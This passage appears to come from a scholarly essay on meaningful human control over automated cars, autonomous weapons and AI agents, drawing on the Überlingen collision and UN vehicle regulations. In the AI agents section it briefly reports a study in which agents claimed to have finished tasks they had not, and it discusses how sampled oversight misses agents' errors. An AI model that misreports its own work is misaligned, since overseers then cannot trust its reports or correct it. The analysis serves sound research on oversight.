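| Stay alert | Describes how they watch their surroundings | 17 |
| | Depends on being on a highway | 7 |
| | Depends on which system is on | 26 |
| Be ready to correct the car | Keeps control of the steering wheel | 19 |
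| | Keeps control of the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on which system is on | 28 |
| Remain responsible for the car | Agrees | 19 |

The drivers were most consistent about responsibility, where all the answers that Suryana and colleagues counted agreed. One driver expected to lose in court if he tried to blame Autopilot. That is closer to fear of legal liability than to a sense of moral responsibility, but it shows he knew others would hold him accountable.

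The drivers were much less consistent about staying alert and ready to act. The most common answer was that it depended on the system. With Autopilot on a quiet highway, people described relaxing and looking at the scenery. Some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough for the sensor to detect it, or jiggled the wheel when the car prompted them. With FSD Beta, they said they were ready to take over at any moment, and one described himself as "hyper aware".

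FSD Beta did more of the driving than Autopilot, yet drivers watched it more closely, which suggests that attention does not simply fall as the car does more. Trust seems to explain the difference. Drivers trusted Autopilot more because it made fewer mistakes on the roads where they used it, and Suryana and colleagues found that the more confident drivers were, the less prepared they were to intervene. FSD Beta's poor tracking therefore seems to have helped keep its drivers alert. If so, their attention would probably fall as the software improved.

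Other factors might explain part of the difference. Drivers used FSD Beta more in towns, where there is more to watch in any car. Tesla had also warned them to be careful and was collecting data on their driving to decide whether they could keep using the system.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies the requirements of meaningful human control. Their test of knowledge was fairly easy, because it asked whether drivers knew that they should stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, while (a) requires knowledge of the car itself. A driver could know every instruction in the manual and not know that low sun can blind the cameras. Suryana and colleagues do cite another analysis of the interviews, which found that drivers generally understood the limits of the system, but even these drivers became less vigilant on the highway. The tracing level depends on the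 lower of a person's two marks, so the drivers' strong sense of being answerable could not make up for this.

### Drivers who feel more alert

Some drivers said automation made them more attentive. One usually looked straight ahead when he drove himself, but with Autopilot on he could watch all the mirrors. Others said they looked further down the road and got less tired. Another liked to compare the car's display with what he could see, to check whether the car had missed anything.

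These reports are plausible. Keeping a car in its lane takes effort, so a driver who no longer has to do it has attention to spare. Whether awareness falls depends on how the driver uses that attention. The driver with the mirrors looked for hazards, while another read signs along the road. A display of what the car has detected gives drivers something to check, and they have more reason to check it in heavy traffic than on an empty highway. Researchers have also used simulators to test steering shared by driver and car, as another way to keep people involved.

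Feeling safe or alert is weak evidence, however. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) examines how the same group of drivers described accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. In 13 of the 54 cases where the driver felt safe, the car had not done what the driver wanted. Some of these drivers felt safe because they were ready to intervene, like the one who kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others assumed that the car knew better, like the one who was impressed that it had moved into a lane that turned out, ten seconds later, to be faster. That assumption gives drivers a reason to stop checking what the car does.

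People who volunteer for an interview about their car may want to sound like careful drivers. Measuring where they look and how they steer would help, but only partly. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, concludes from simulator experiments that such data can capture some aspects of tracking, but that we cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. A driver who never takes her eyes off the road may still misunderstand what the car can do. She may also not feel responsible for it, especially if, as Suryana proposes, operators feel responsible only while they perceive a possible hazard.

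### Why the people behind the system understand it less

It is difficult for somebody further up the chain of command to make up for an operator's poor understanding. Saxon's list of what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon shows why. The general can look up the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, which added autonomy hardly changes. But whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war depends on where it is used and on everything it responds to there. Saxon expects autonomous weapons to add to the already heavy demands on generals. Generals may also be tempted to accept less human judgement because speed is a military advantage.

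The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of facts a weapon takes into account. A general can say in one sentence what a missile does if it homes in on one type of radar. But if a weapon takes into account 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the target is moving, whether there is a school nearby and whether anybody is trying to surrender, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Nobody can go through them all before an attack.

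A weapon that tracked reasons perfectly would be easier to understand, because a general who knew those reasons could predict what it would do, as she can with a well-trained officer. But real systems track reasons imperfectly, so to understand a system's limits she must also know where it goes wrong. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background looked, on ordinary pictures, just like one that had learned to recognise the animals. As a system improves, its mistakes become rarer, but they do not necessarily become easier to predict. The general will have no warning of the few cases where her expectations are wrong.

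Designers can sometimes fill the gap because they know how the system works, but this is less true of systems that learn. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People can specify the outcome they want from such a program, but they cannot control how it gets there and may not understand how it does.

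That alone does not violate (a), which requires understanding what the system can do and what effects it may have, not how it works inside. Doctors used general anaesthetics safely for a long time without knowing exactly how they worked, but they had records of very many patients in similar conditions. A weapon's designers have their own test results, but a commander may use the weapon somewhere unlike any test site. The more settings a system has to handle, the more testing its designers need before they can claim to understand what it will do.

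Leaving the last step to a person does not solve this problem either. Schwarz describes ATLAS, a US Army programme that aims to let the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, but does not fire. The crew may not know what the software left out, and some of the time saved is time they would have used to form their own view. The 2014 meta-analysis would classify such a list as support for analysing information, but in practice it may also largely determine what the crew chooses, because they are unlikely to choose something that is not on it.

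Schwarz goes further and argues that systems like this shape how their operators think, so we should not imagine the operator as standing outside the system and directing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also treat the person and the machine as parts of one mechanism, but they believe that people can make this mechanism their own. The disagreement is about whether commanders who have learned to think in terms of the software's lists still bring their own reasons to the decision. If they do not, they are uncomfortably similar to the brainwashed person. Schwarz's case, based on the philosophy of technology and descriptions of military programmes, is enough to show that the danger is real, but we would need studies of operators to know how common it is.

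### Agents that act in long chains

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning its own steps and using tools to carry them out. The person who delegates work to one is often both its operator and the person who decided to deploy it, so she faces both problems. Baum and colleagues use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervision, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and unusual events start to look normal.

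Managers have other ways of finding out whether they can rely on the people they delegate to. They can ask a new secretary why confidentiality matters and tell from the answer whether he has understood, and he has probably picked up the habits of the profession. Baum and colleagues argue that neither is reliably available with an AI agent, because it has no professional upbringing and a conversation with it may not change how it behaves afterwards. So the research leader in their example cannot come to understand her agent the way she would a human secretary.

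She might rely on the agent's own reports instead, but these can be false. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make working agents fail and found eleven kinds of failure. In one, agents reported completing a task when they had not.

If the research leader checks only a sample of the agent's work, she can easily miss a single serious mistake. Suppose the agent handles 1,600 items a week and she reads 80 of them at random. She has a 5 per cent chance of seeing any particular item, so she will probably miss the one message that gives away an unpublished manuscript. A pattern is easier to find. If the agent refused meetings to 45 of 50 students but only 5 of 50 journalists, she could see the difference by counting refusals by type of person, provided she thought to do so.

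Baum and colleagues therefore want to put much of the oversight before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, the research leader writes a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she checks the agent's actions against the agenda and revises it. This check is especially useful for (a) because it shows her how the agent acts on her instructions and sometimes reminds her of commitments she had never thought to write down.

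For (b), they rely on an idea that Maximilian Kiener, one of the four authors, calls strict moral answerability. Someone who is answerable for a harm owes an explanation to the people it affected, but does not necessarily deserve blame. Answerability is strict if the person owes that explanation even when they did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity is enough. The research leader may have been unable to foresee a particular leak, but she had the chance to take precautions against leaks in general.

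This account secures (b) better than (a). If the research leader knows in advance that she will owe an explanation whatever happens, she knows that she is answerable. But she might truthfully explain that she wrote a careful agenda and has no idea why the agent ignored it, which would not show that she understood the agent. Baum and colleagues see part of this problem. They say that someone who merely goes through the motions has not met her obligation, and they warn that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They also think people should not deploy a high-risk agent until they can inspect and correct it properly.

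Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure how closely people read their agents' records. The research on drivers gives some reason for concern. After months of finding nothing wrong, the research leader has much the same reason to stop reading carefully as a driver has to stop watching a reliable car.

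## How can measures that keep a person accountable make the system respond worse?

Designers who expect people to stop paying attention can give them more to do. They can let pilots override a system, require officers to approve every attack, or give drivers tasks or warnings that keep them alert. Designers adopt these measures to support tracing, since people who step in, sign off or stay worried are less likely to forget that they are answerable. But tracking is a property of the whole system, including the people in it, so once a person can change what the system does, their delays and mistakes become part of how the system responds.

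### The power to override

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing everyone on both planes. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. At cruising height it gives the pilots a traffic alert about 48 seconds before that moment, and at about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate so that if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend.

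In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar data and the TCAS units. The planes were on crossing courses at about 36,000 feet, under the same controller in Zurich.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic | TCAS alerts the crew to traffic |
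| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the pilot begins about two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

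In the Tupolev, the co-pilot remarked that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had some grounds for following the controller. Their operations manual described looking out and obeying the controller as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. The international procedures of the time also left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict.

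Such a rule makes sense for tracing, because a captain with full authority can answer for whatever the aircraft does. The BFU agreed that the pilot should in principle have the final say, but pointed out that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The controller had a worse basis for his decisions that night. He was working alone at two screens because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had disconnected the display that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was missing. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him eleven times, but his direct lines were off.

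The BFU found that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The planes would also have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both descended. Overriding TCAS was therefore worse than an ordinary mistake by one crew, since it undid one half of a manoeuvre while the other crew carried out the other half.

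Eight weeks later, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, told governments that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions should follow the advisory, and that the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the controller's instructions (ICAO, 2002). ICAO explained that controllers may not know about an advisory and may contradict it by accident. It had already circulated the rule for pilots in training material in 1997, but the manuals and procedures that crews used did not all agree with it. ICAO approved clearer procedures for 2003.

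Britain's current rule, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless that would endanger the aircraft. The controller keeps authority until the advisory comes and regains it when the danger has passed. *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a safety bulletin for pilots and controllers, describes crews who ignored the controller after only a traffic alert, and calls their manoeuvres unnecessary.

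According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, pilots should follow a TCAS advisory even when they feel sure they can see the other plane and judge for themselves, because they may be looking at the wrong aircraft. The notice also supports trusting TCAS over the controller, because the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately. At Zurich, the radar picture changed only every 12 seconds, a third of the time between the first advisory and the collision.

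Aviation regulators therefore limited when pilots can override TCAS. Pilots can still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and they train for situations in which they must obey one. A captain who knows in advance why she has to follow TCAS for half a minute understands the system at least as well as one who is free to ignore it.

### Approving each attack

Peter Asaro's requirement that a person make a "near-time decision" to start each attack addresses a real weakness in autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him and other critics that the robots of the time could not weigh military necessity or the proportionate use of force, or reliably tell uninvolved civilians from those who seemed to be taking part in armed resistance. A weapon that started attacks without supervision on an ordinary battlefield would therefore fail to track the commander's reasons.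 When a machine is this poor at a task, having a competent person decide each case improves both tracking and tracing.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the claim that every attack needs a human decision close to it in time. They argue that a person can control an attack without acting shortly before it, and that someone who approves an attack by reflex does not control it.

Roorda argues that relying on targeting procedure keeps someone in control of the weapon. If commanders follow the procedure properly, they will use the weapon only where it can behave as they intend. If they use it elsewhere, any harm traces back to their own culpable decision. This argument does not cover a commander who follows the procedure in good faith but is wrong about what the weapon will do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this could easily happen, because a procedure does not ensure that commanders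 understand the weapon. They agree with Roorda that legal and social practices help to create responsibility, but think those practices would have to improve, and that armed forces would have to restrict such weapons to suitable operations.

While this dispute is mainly about whether human approval is necessary for control, Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, asks whether it makes weapons work worse. Her example is Aegis, the combat system on some American warships, which can deal with more than 100 targets at once. Suppose an officer needed ten seconds to check each of 100 incoming missiles. The last one would wait almost 17 minutes, in which time a missile at the speed of sound would fly about 340 kilometres. A defence this slow would not respond to the crew's reasons for wanting to survive. In practice, the commander chooses beforehand how much Aegis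 may do alone against each kind of threat, so only some decisions wait for a person.

Human approval can also fail when there is plenty of time. Davidovic describes how developers test a weapon together with its operators. If operators keep rejecting correct suggestions, perhaps because an object beside the target looks like a school bus, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. Each change may improve accuracy in the tests, but the operators gradually lose the habits and information that would let them disagree. Their approval is then little evidence that the target is legitimate. Davidovic argues this without data on how often it happens.

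Davidovic also doubts that approving each target matters morally in itself. She compares an officer who picks out one enemy fighter, because he carries a rocket launcher towards a base and wears an enemy uniform, with an officer who tells a defence system to attack anyone who fits that description in that place. If the information is equally good, she sees no significant moral difference. That is a hard condition to meet, because the second officer's information is older by the time of the attack. If the fighter drops the launcher and raises his hands, an officer watching him will notice, but the system will detect the surrender only if someone included it in the description. So whether Roorda's procedures are enough depends on how much can change between the order and the attack, which is far more during an afternoon in a town than in the 30 seconds before a missile arrives.

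American policy offers a compromise. As Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a 2012 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require approval of every strike. If a weapon cannot complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions, it should request further input or stop. This saves the operator's attention for doubtful cases. But the weapon has to detect those cases, and a classifier may be confident even when it is wrong, such as when it mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf.

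### Keeping the operator busy or worried

Suryana argues that the "only way" to keep operators feeling responsible during automated driving is to ensure that they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This is one of Suryana's doctoral propositions, short statements that candidates in the Netherlands must be ready to defend along with their thesis.

The proposition draws on the interviews with Tesla drivers, which support a link between hazard and attention better than a link between hazard and responsibility. The drivers' alertness varied with the system they were using, but those who talked about responsibility consistently accepted it. Suryana could answer that accepting responsibility in an interview is different from feeling it on a quiet motorway. The proposition also depends on what "potentially" means. Any car moving at 120 kilometres an hour is potentially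 hazardous in a broad sense, so the driver would only need to remember that. In a narrower sense, she must expect something to go wrong soon, but something else could probably make her feel responsible, just as a night nurse can feel responsible for patients who are sleeping peacefully.

Even if Suryana is right on the narrow reading, a designer cannot simply supply the hazard. The most direct way would be to leave the car worse at driving than it could be, so that its mistakes keep the driver alert. This would put cyclists and passengers at risk to keep her attentive, and the car would respond less well to their reasons.

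The designer could instead stage fictitious hazards. Airport security software does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener straight afterwards that the weapon was fictitious. A screener who is fooled loses a few seconds, but a driver who brakes for a fictitious pedestrian may cause a real crash. She will also learn that most warnings are false. If the car stages one hazard an hour and a real one arises every 100 hours, only one warning in 101 is genuine. She would nearly always be right to ignore the warnings, and she would have a false idea of what the car can do, which damages sub-condition (a).

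Showing the driver only real dangers would be more honest. But the better the car becomes, the fewer there are to show. A driver who worried continuously about a very reliable car would be misjudging it, and she would also lose much of the benefit she bought the car for.

Giving the driver routine tasks avoids the deception, but the driver's lapses then affect the driving again. The right amount of work is also hard to find. The Zurich controller often worked alone on quiet nights, and the BFU thought he was usually more likely to lose track of the traffic from having too little to do than too much. On the night of the collision, however, he had too much to do, and a late Airbus, a faulty phone system and two radio frequencies took his attention from the two planes he needed to watch.

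### What happens when people and AI decide together

These cases show that a person can make a system respond worse, but not how often. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone investigated this by searching for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 studies with 370 comparisons, and compared each combination with the better of people alone and AI alone. This test is stricter than asking whether AI helps people, and it is the right one for a designer who could leave the person out.

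On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), though they did better than people alone. When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one of the experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, people judged correctly whether hotel reviews were fake 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

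Combinations showed losses in tasks that involved making a decision, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand. They did significantly better than this in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or pictures. Creative tasks showed a small average gain, but they supplied only about a tenth of the comparisons, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Approving an attack or an agent's message is a decision, so these results suggest that approval may not improve responses.

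Most of this research predates the spread of capable chatbots. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain were given descriptions of medical problems. Some consulted a chatbot, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, about what was wrong and where to seek help. Working alone from the full description, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group without them. The comparison puts the people at a disadvantage, because they had to work out which details to pass on, and newer chatbots may ask better questions. The experiment still shows that a system can perform much worse when people use it than when it works alone.

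### When a human check helps

Despite these averages, a person who does worse than the system on ordinary cases may still catch one that the system cannot recognise. Experiments rarely test this, because they mostly use familiar kinds of cases with answers that the researchers already know.

We can work out what the reply requires. Let *e* be the share of cases that the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of the system's correct decisions that the person spoils. If all errors are equally serious, the check helps when

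*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose a person corrects half of a system's errors but changes 5 per cent of its correct decisions to wrong ones. If the system gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, she corrects 100 errors and introduces 40. If the system improves and gets only 10 wrong, she corrects 5 and introduces about 50, so she now makes the results worse even though her skill has not changed. Her involvement is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are more than about ten times as serious as those she introduces. That could be true if she stops a weapon from striking a school bus and her mistaken refusals result in missed targets.

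The check therefore has to correct many errors, or very serious ones, without making much else worse. For this the person needs enough time, information that does not come from the system, and a real option to refuse. Stanislav Petrov had all three in 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. He had a few minutes to decide. He knew that a real first strike would probably involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was able to report a false alarm instead of an attack, and he did. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. We can't infer from one success how often such officers would wrongly dismiss a real attack, but the case shows that a person can recognise a situation that a system was not built to recognise.

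The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the first advisory, in the dark. Their independent information came from a controller who told them about traffic to their right when the Boeing was on their left. The Boeing's crew might have had a better reason to override. In the 2018 account of meaningful human control, one warranted case for overriding the system is when the other pilot is obviously doing so. TCAS could reverse an advisory if a crew went the wrong way, but the conditions for a reversal were not met. If the Boeing's pilots had known in time that the Tupolev was also descending, they would have known that their own advisory was dangerous. But they would have needed to be sure, since guessing wrong would have caused the accident that the coordinated advisories were meant to prevent.

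People can easily lose independent information without noticing. If a classifier wrongly labels an animal "wolf" because there is snow in the photograph, a person needs to see the photograph as well as the label to correct the error. They can lose the option to refuse in the same way. An officer may formally be free to reject a target, but if every refusal sets off an inquiry and no approval ever does, she will learn to approve. A driver may be able to refuse an automated manoeuvre only by grabbing the wheel at high speed, which is often more dangerous than the manoeuvre.

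When these conditions are missing, the check may reduce tracking without increasing tracing. An officer may have ten seconds to decide, see only the software's own summary and never have known anyone to refuse. She may know that she will take the blame, but she understands the weapon no better than before, so her approval cannot raise the tracing level. Her approval still slows the weapon down, so this design is dominated by the same weapon without her approval, which has better tracking and no less tracing.

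## Can minimum levels for each condition settle the conflict?

A regulator can set a minimum level for tracking and another for tracing, reject every design that falls below either, and let manufacturers choose freely among the rest. The regulator has to decide how much of each is enough, but nobody has to decide how much tracking a given gain in tracing is worth.

### Good enough instead of best

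The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice satisficing. Someone selling a house satisfices if she decides on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, instead of holding out for the best one. Van de Poel, who described the value hierarchy, treats satisficing as one way for engineers to deal with conflicting values. For example, CFC refrigerants do not burn, but they destroy the ozone layer. Adding hydrogen to the molecule makes it break down sooner in the air but also makes it more flammable. An engineer choosing a replacement can set a maximum for flammability and another for how long the substance lasts in the atmosphere, then use any substance that meets both.

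Minimum levels suit tracking and tracing because meaningful human control requires both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to this method when they write that we may need a "reasonable threshold" for how much reliability counts as tracking "for a particular purpose". They give no figure, and because the threshold depends on the purpose, a minimum set for a motorway car would not carry over to a care robot.

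Minimum levels alone can allow a design even when another is better on both conditions. Suppose the floors for the five invented designs were 75 for tracking and 50 for tracing. A, B, C and E would all pass, and a manufacturer could choose E, although C scores higher on both. The regulator can prevent this by also rejecting dominated designs. It can do so before or after applying the floors with the same result, because any design that dominates a passing design must also pass.

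Minimum levels also give a manufacturer no reason to improve a design that already meets them. Suryana proposes treating meaningful human control as a principle to guide design rather than an end-state, and predicts that nobody will ever call a system "fully" under such control. A regulator can accept this and still set minimum levels, as long as passing means only that the design is acceptable for now.

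### What floors do to the invented designs

A scored 80 for tracking and 95 for tracing, B 88 and 80, C 94 and 55, D 97 and 20, and E 90 and 50.

| Tracking floor | Tracing floor | Designs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 75 | B |
| 75 | 75 | A and B |
| 90 | 75 | None |

The floors in the top row settle the conflict. Those in the middle row don't rank A and B, so the manufacturer decides, and it will probably build B if customers pay more for automation. That may be a good result, but the cyclists who share the road with the car have no say in it. The floors in the bottom row reveal a conflict but don't determine how to resolve it, for example by banning the car or lowering a floor.

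### Floors in UN Regulation 157

Carmakers already have to meet minimum levels for both conditions. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governments agreed at the World Forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Unlike a level 2 car, a car with such a system drives itself, but the driver has to be available to take over when the system alerts them.

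The regulation came into force in January 2021, according to UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*, and originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. The table gives the main numbers in that version and the condition each mainly protects.

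| What the car must do | Number | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its distance from the vehicle ahead | At least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h | Tracking |
| Avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view | At speeds up to 60 km/h | Tracking |
| Brake gently when it stops because nobody has taken over | Normally no harder than 4 m/s² | Tracking |
| Ask the driver to take over if he leaves his seat | After more than 1 second | Tracing |
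| Check that the driver is available | Two signs, such as blinking or moving his head, within 30 seconds | Tracing |
| Ask an unavailable driver to take over if he ignores a warning | After 15 seconds at the latest | Tracing |
| Make its request more urgent | After 4 seconds at the latest | Tracing |
| Give the driver time before it starts to stop by itself | At least 10 seconds | Tracing |

The rule for vehicles that cut in shows how drafters can derive a tracking floor from physics. Suppose another vehicle pulls into the lane at a speed *v* metres per second slower than the car. Braking at 6 m/s² removes the difference over a distance of *v*²/12 metres, which the car would otherwise close in *v*/12 seconds. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than:

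*v*/12 + 0.35 seconds

The extra 0.35 seconds leaves some time to react. If the other vehicle is 36 km/h slower, *v* is 10 and the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The rule applies only if the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the gap is smaller, the car does not have to avoid the collision, but it must still try to reduce the risk. In situations the numbers do not cover, it must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

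The minimum levels for tracing are less demanding than they look. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after blinking and moving his head. The car may take 30 seconds to conclude that he is unavailable, warn him for 15 seconds, and then ask him to take over for at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop. It could therefore drive for 55 seconds with a sleeping driver, covering about two kilometres at 130 km/h. The drafters could accept this because the car must meet the minimum levels for tracking the whole time. The driver must be available but does not have to follow what the car is doing. He can use the car's screen for something else until the car asks him to take over, when it must switch off whatever he was watching.

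The ten seconds affect both conditions. They give the driver time to work out what is happening, but the car has to keep driving in the meantime, even if a failed sensor triggered the takeover request. After a severe failure, the car may start to stop immediately. The regulation also lets the driver override the system at any time, except that the car may weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. In both cases the drafters allowed the driver less time or authority when the danger is great enough.

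The car must also carry a recorder that lets investigators reconstruct the interactions between the system and the driver. This helps them establish who was driving when something went wrong, but not whether the driver understood the system.

### Floors for level 2 cars

UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which UNECE (2024) treats as level 2. It sets minimum safety requirements that apply whatever technology the manufacturer uses. The system's support must not harm road safety or the driver's control over the car. The first requirement protects tracking, and the second protects tracing.

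This seems to set the minimum levels by comparison with a driver who has no such support. On a strict reading, the tracing condition would be very hard to meet, because a driver who loses track of the situation as the car does more has less control, even if the car still responds to her steering. Whether a hands-off car passes therefore depends on what regulators count as control and how they check for it. Regulators are paying more attention to drivers losing track. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, lists two proposals that the World Forum could consider in March 2026, for systems that warn drowsy drivers and distracted drivers.

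### Who sets the floors

Companies help write the minimum levels they have to meet. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, a log of the drafting papers, lists definitions proposed in January 2019 by OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, and a version of Germany's draft with the associations' additions. It also lists a February 2020 paper from Germany explaining its requirements for vehicles that cut in, and OICA's own criteria, submitted two days later.

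The companies know more than anyone else about what their brakes and sensors can do, and they can propose figures, but governments have the final vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* reports that 37 of the 59 parties to the regulation were present to vote on a later amendment, and all 37 voted in favour. The amendment restricted lane changes to roads where the car can judge and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. Still, every tenth of a second that a stricter rule demands costs a carmaker money, while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone on the road, few of whom will ever hear of the meeting.

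Setting floors can also be a hidden way of weighing the conditions. If a regulator has seen the scores of the five designs, setting the floors at 85 and 75 amounts to choosing design B. So the reasons for a floor must not depend on which designs pass it.

The "competent and careful human driver" standard is a reason of this kind for a minimum level of tracking, because we can study how well such drivers do before anybody builds the car. For tracing, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for psychological and social research on whether drivers are able and motivated to do what a system requires of them. A regulator could measure how long ordinary drivers take to understand a situation after looking up from a screen, and set the takeover time accordingly.

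Some experts doubt that any such time would be enough. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report a workshop with eleven participants from universities, industry and government. The participants agreed that it is unrealistic and potentially dangerous to expect level 3 drivers to intervene when necessary. They also considered existing policies vague about how regulators should assess human control. These are opinions rather than measurements. Regulation 157 partly addresses the concern about drivers, because the car stops if the driver does not respond. But if the car cannot reach a better place, it may stop in its own lane, which is unsafe on a motorway.

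In June 2026 the World Forum took a different approach for cars that need no driver, adopting what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case, an evidence-backed argument in which the manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. This is more flexible than a list of numbers, since a manufacturer can address dangers that the drafters didn't foresee. But "no unreasonable risk" still sets a minimum level, and the officials who judge each case have to decide where it lies. With nobody at the wheel, a minimum level for tracing also has to apply to someone other than a driver, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act recognises.

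### When one point decides

Suppose the minimum levels for tracking and tracing are both 80. A and B pass, and the manufacturer builds B. If the regulator raises the tracing minimum to 81, only A passes, and the manufacturer has to replace a car that steers itself with one that only gives warnings. If the regulator raises the tracking minimum to 81 instead, only B passes. A single point probably doesn't matter that much to drivers or cyclists.

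A floor also rules out any design that misses it, however much the design gains on the other condition. Floors of 85 for tracking and 75 for tracing would rule out a sixth design that scored 99 and 74 but allow B, although the sixth design would score 11 points higher than B on tracking and only 6 points lower on tracing.

A defender of minimum levels can reply that every legal limit has this problem. A driver doing 51 km/h in a 50 zone is barely more dangerous than one doing 50, but a limit that police and drivers had to renegotiate on every street would be useless. Manufacturers can plan around a fixed minimum, and they can't argue it down one point at a time. This is a good defence if the measurements are accurate, but if they aren't, measurement error will sometimes decide which designs pass.

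Suppose that a test of tracing has a standard error of 3 points. A design whose true level is 78 would then pass a floor of 80 about one time in four. To be 95 per cent confident that a design has reached a floor, a regulator would have to require a measured score about 5 points higher. If both tests had this error, floors of 85 and 75 would require scores of nearly 90 and 80. B would just pass on tracing but fail on tracking, so none of the five designs would pass. When measurements are uncertain, a regulator must either accept some inadequate designs or reject some adequate ones.

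### Whether the measure is the condition itself

Regulators can enforce a minimum level only for something they can measure, which may not be what they care about. Under Regulation 157, a driver who is reading messages can count as available because he blinks and moves his head, even if he doesn't know what is happening on the road. When he takes over, the car checks whether he is attentive, for instance by detecting that he is mainly looking at the road ahead. This check comes closer to measuring awareness, but a driver can look at the road without understanding why the car has asked him to take over.

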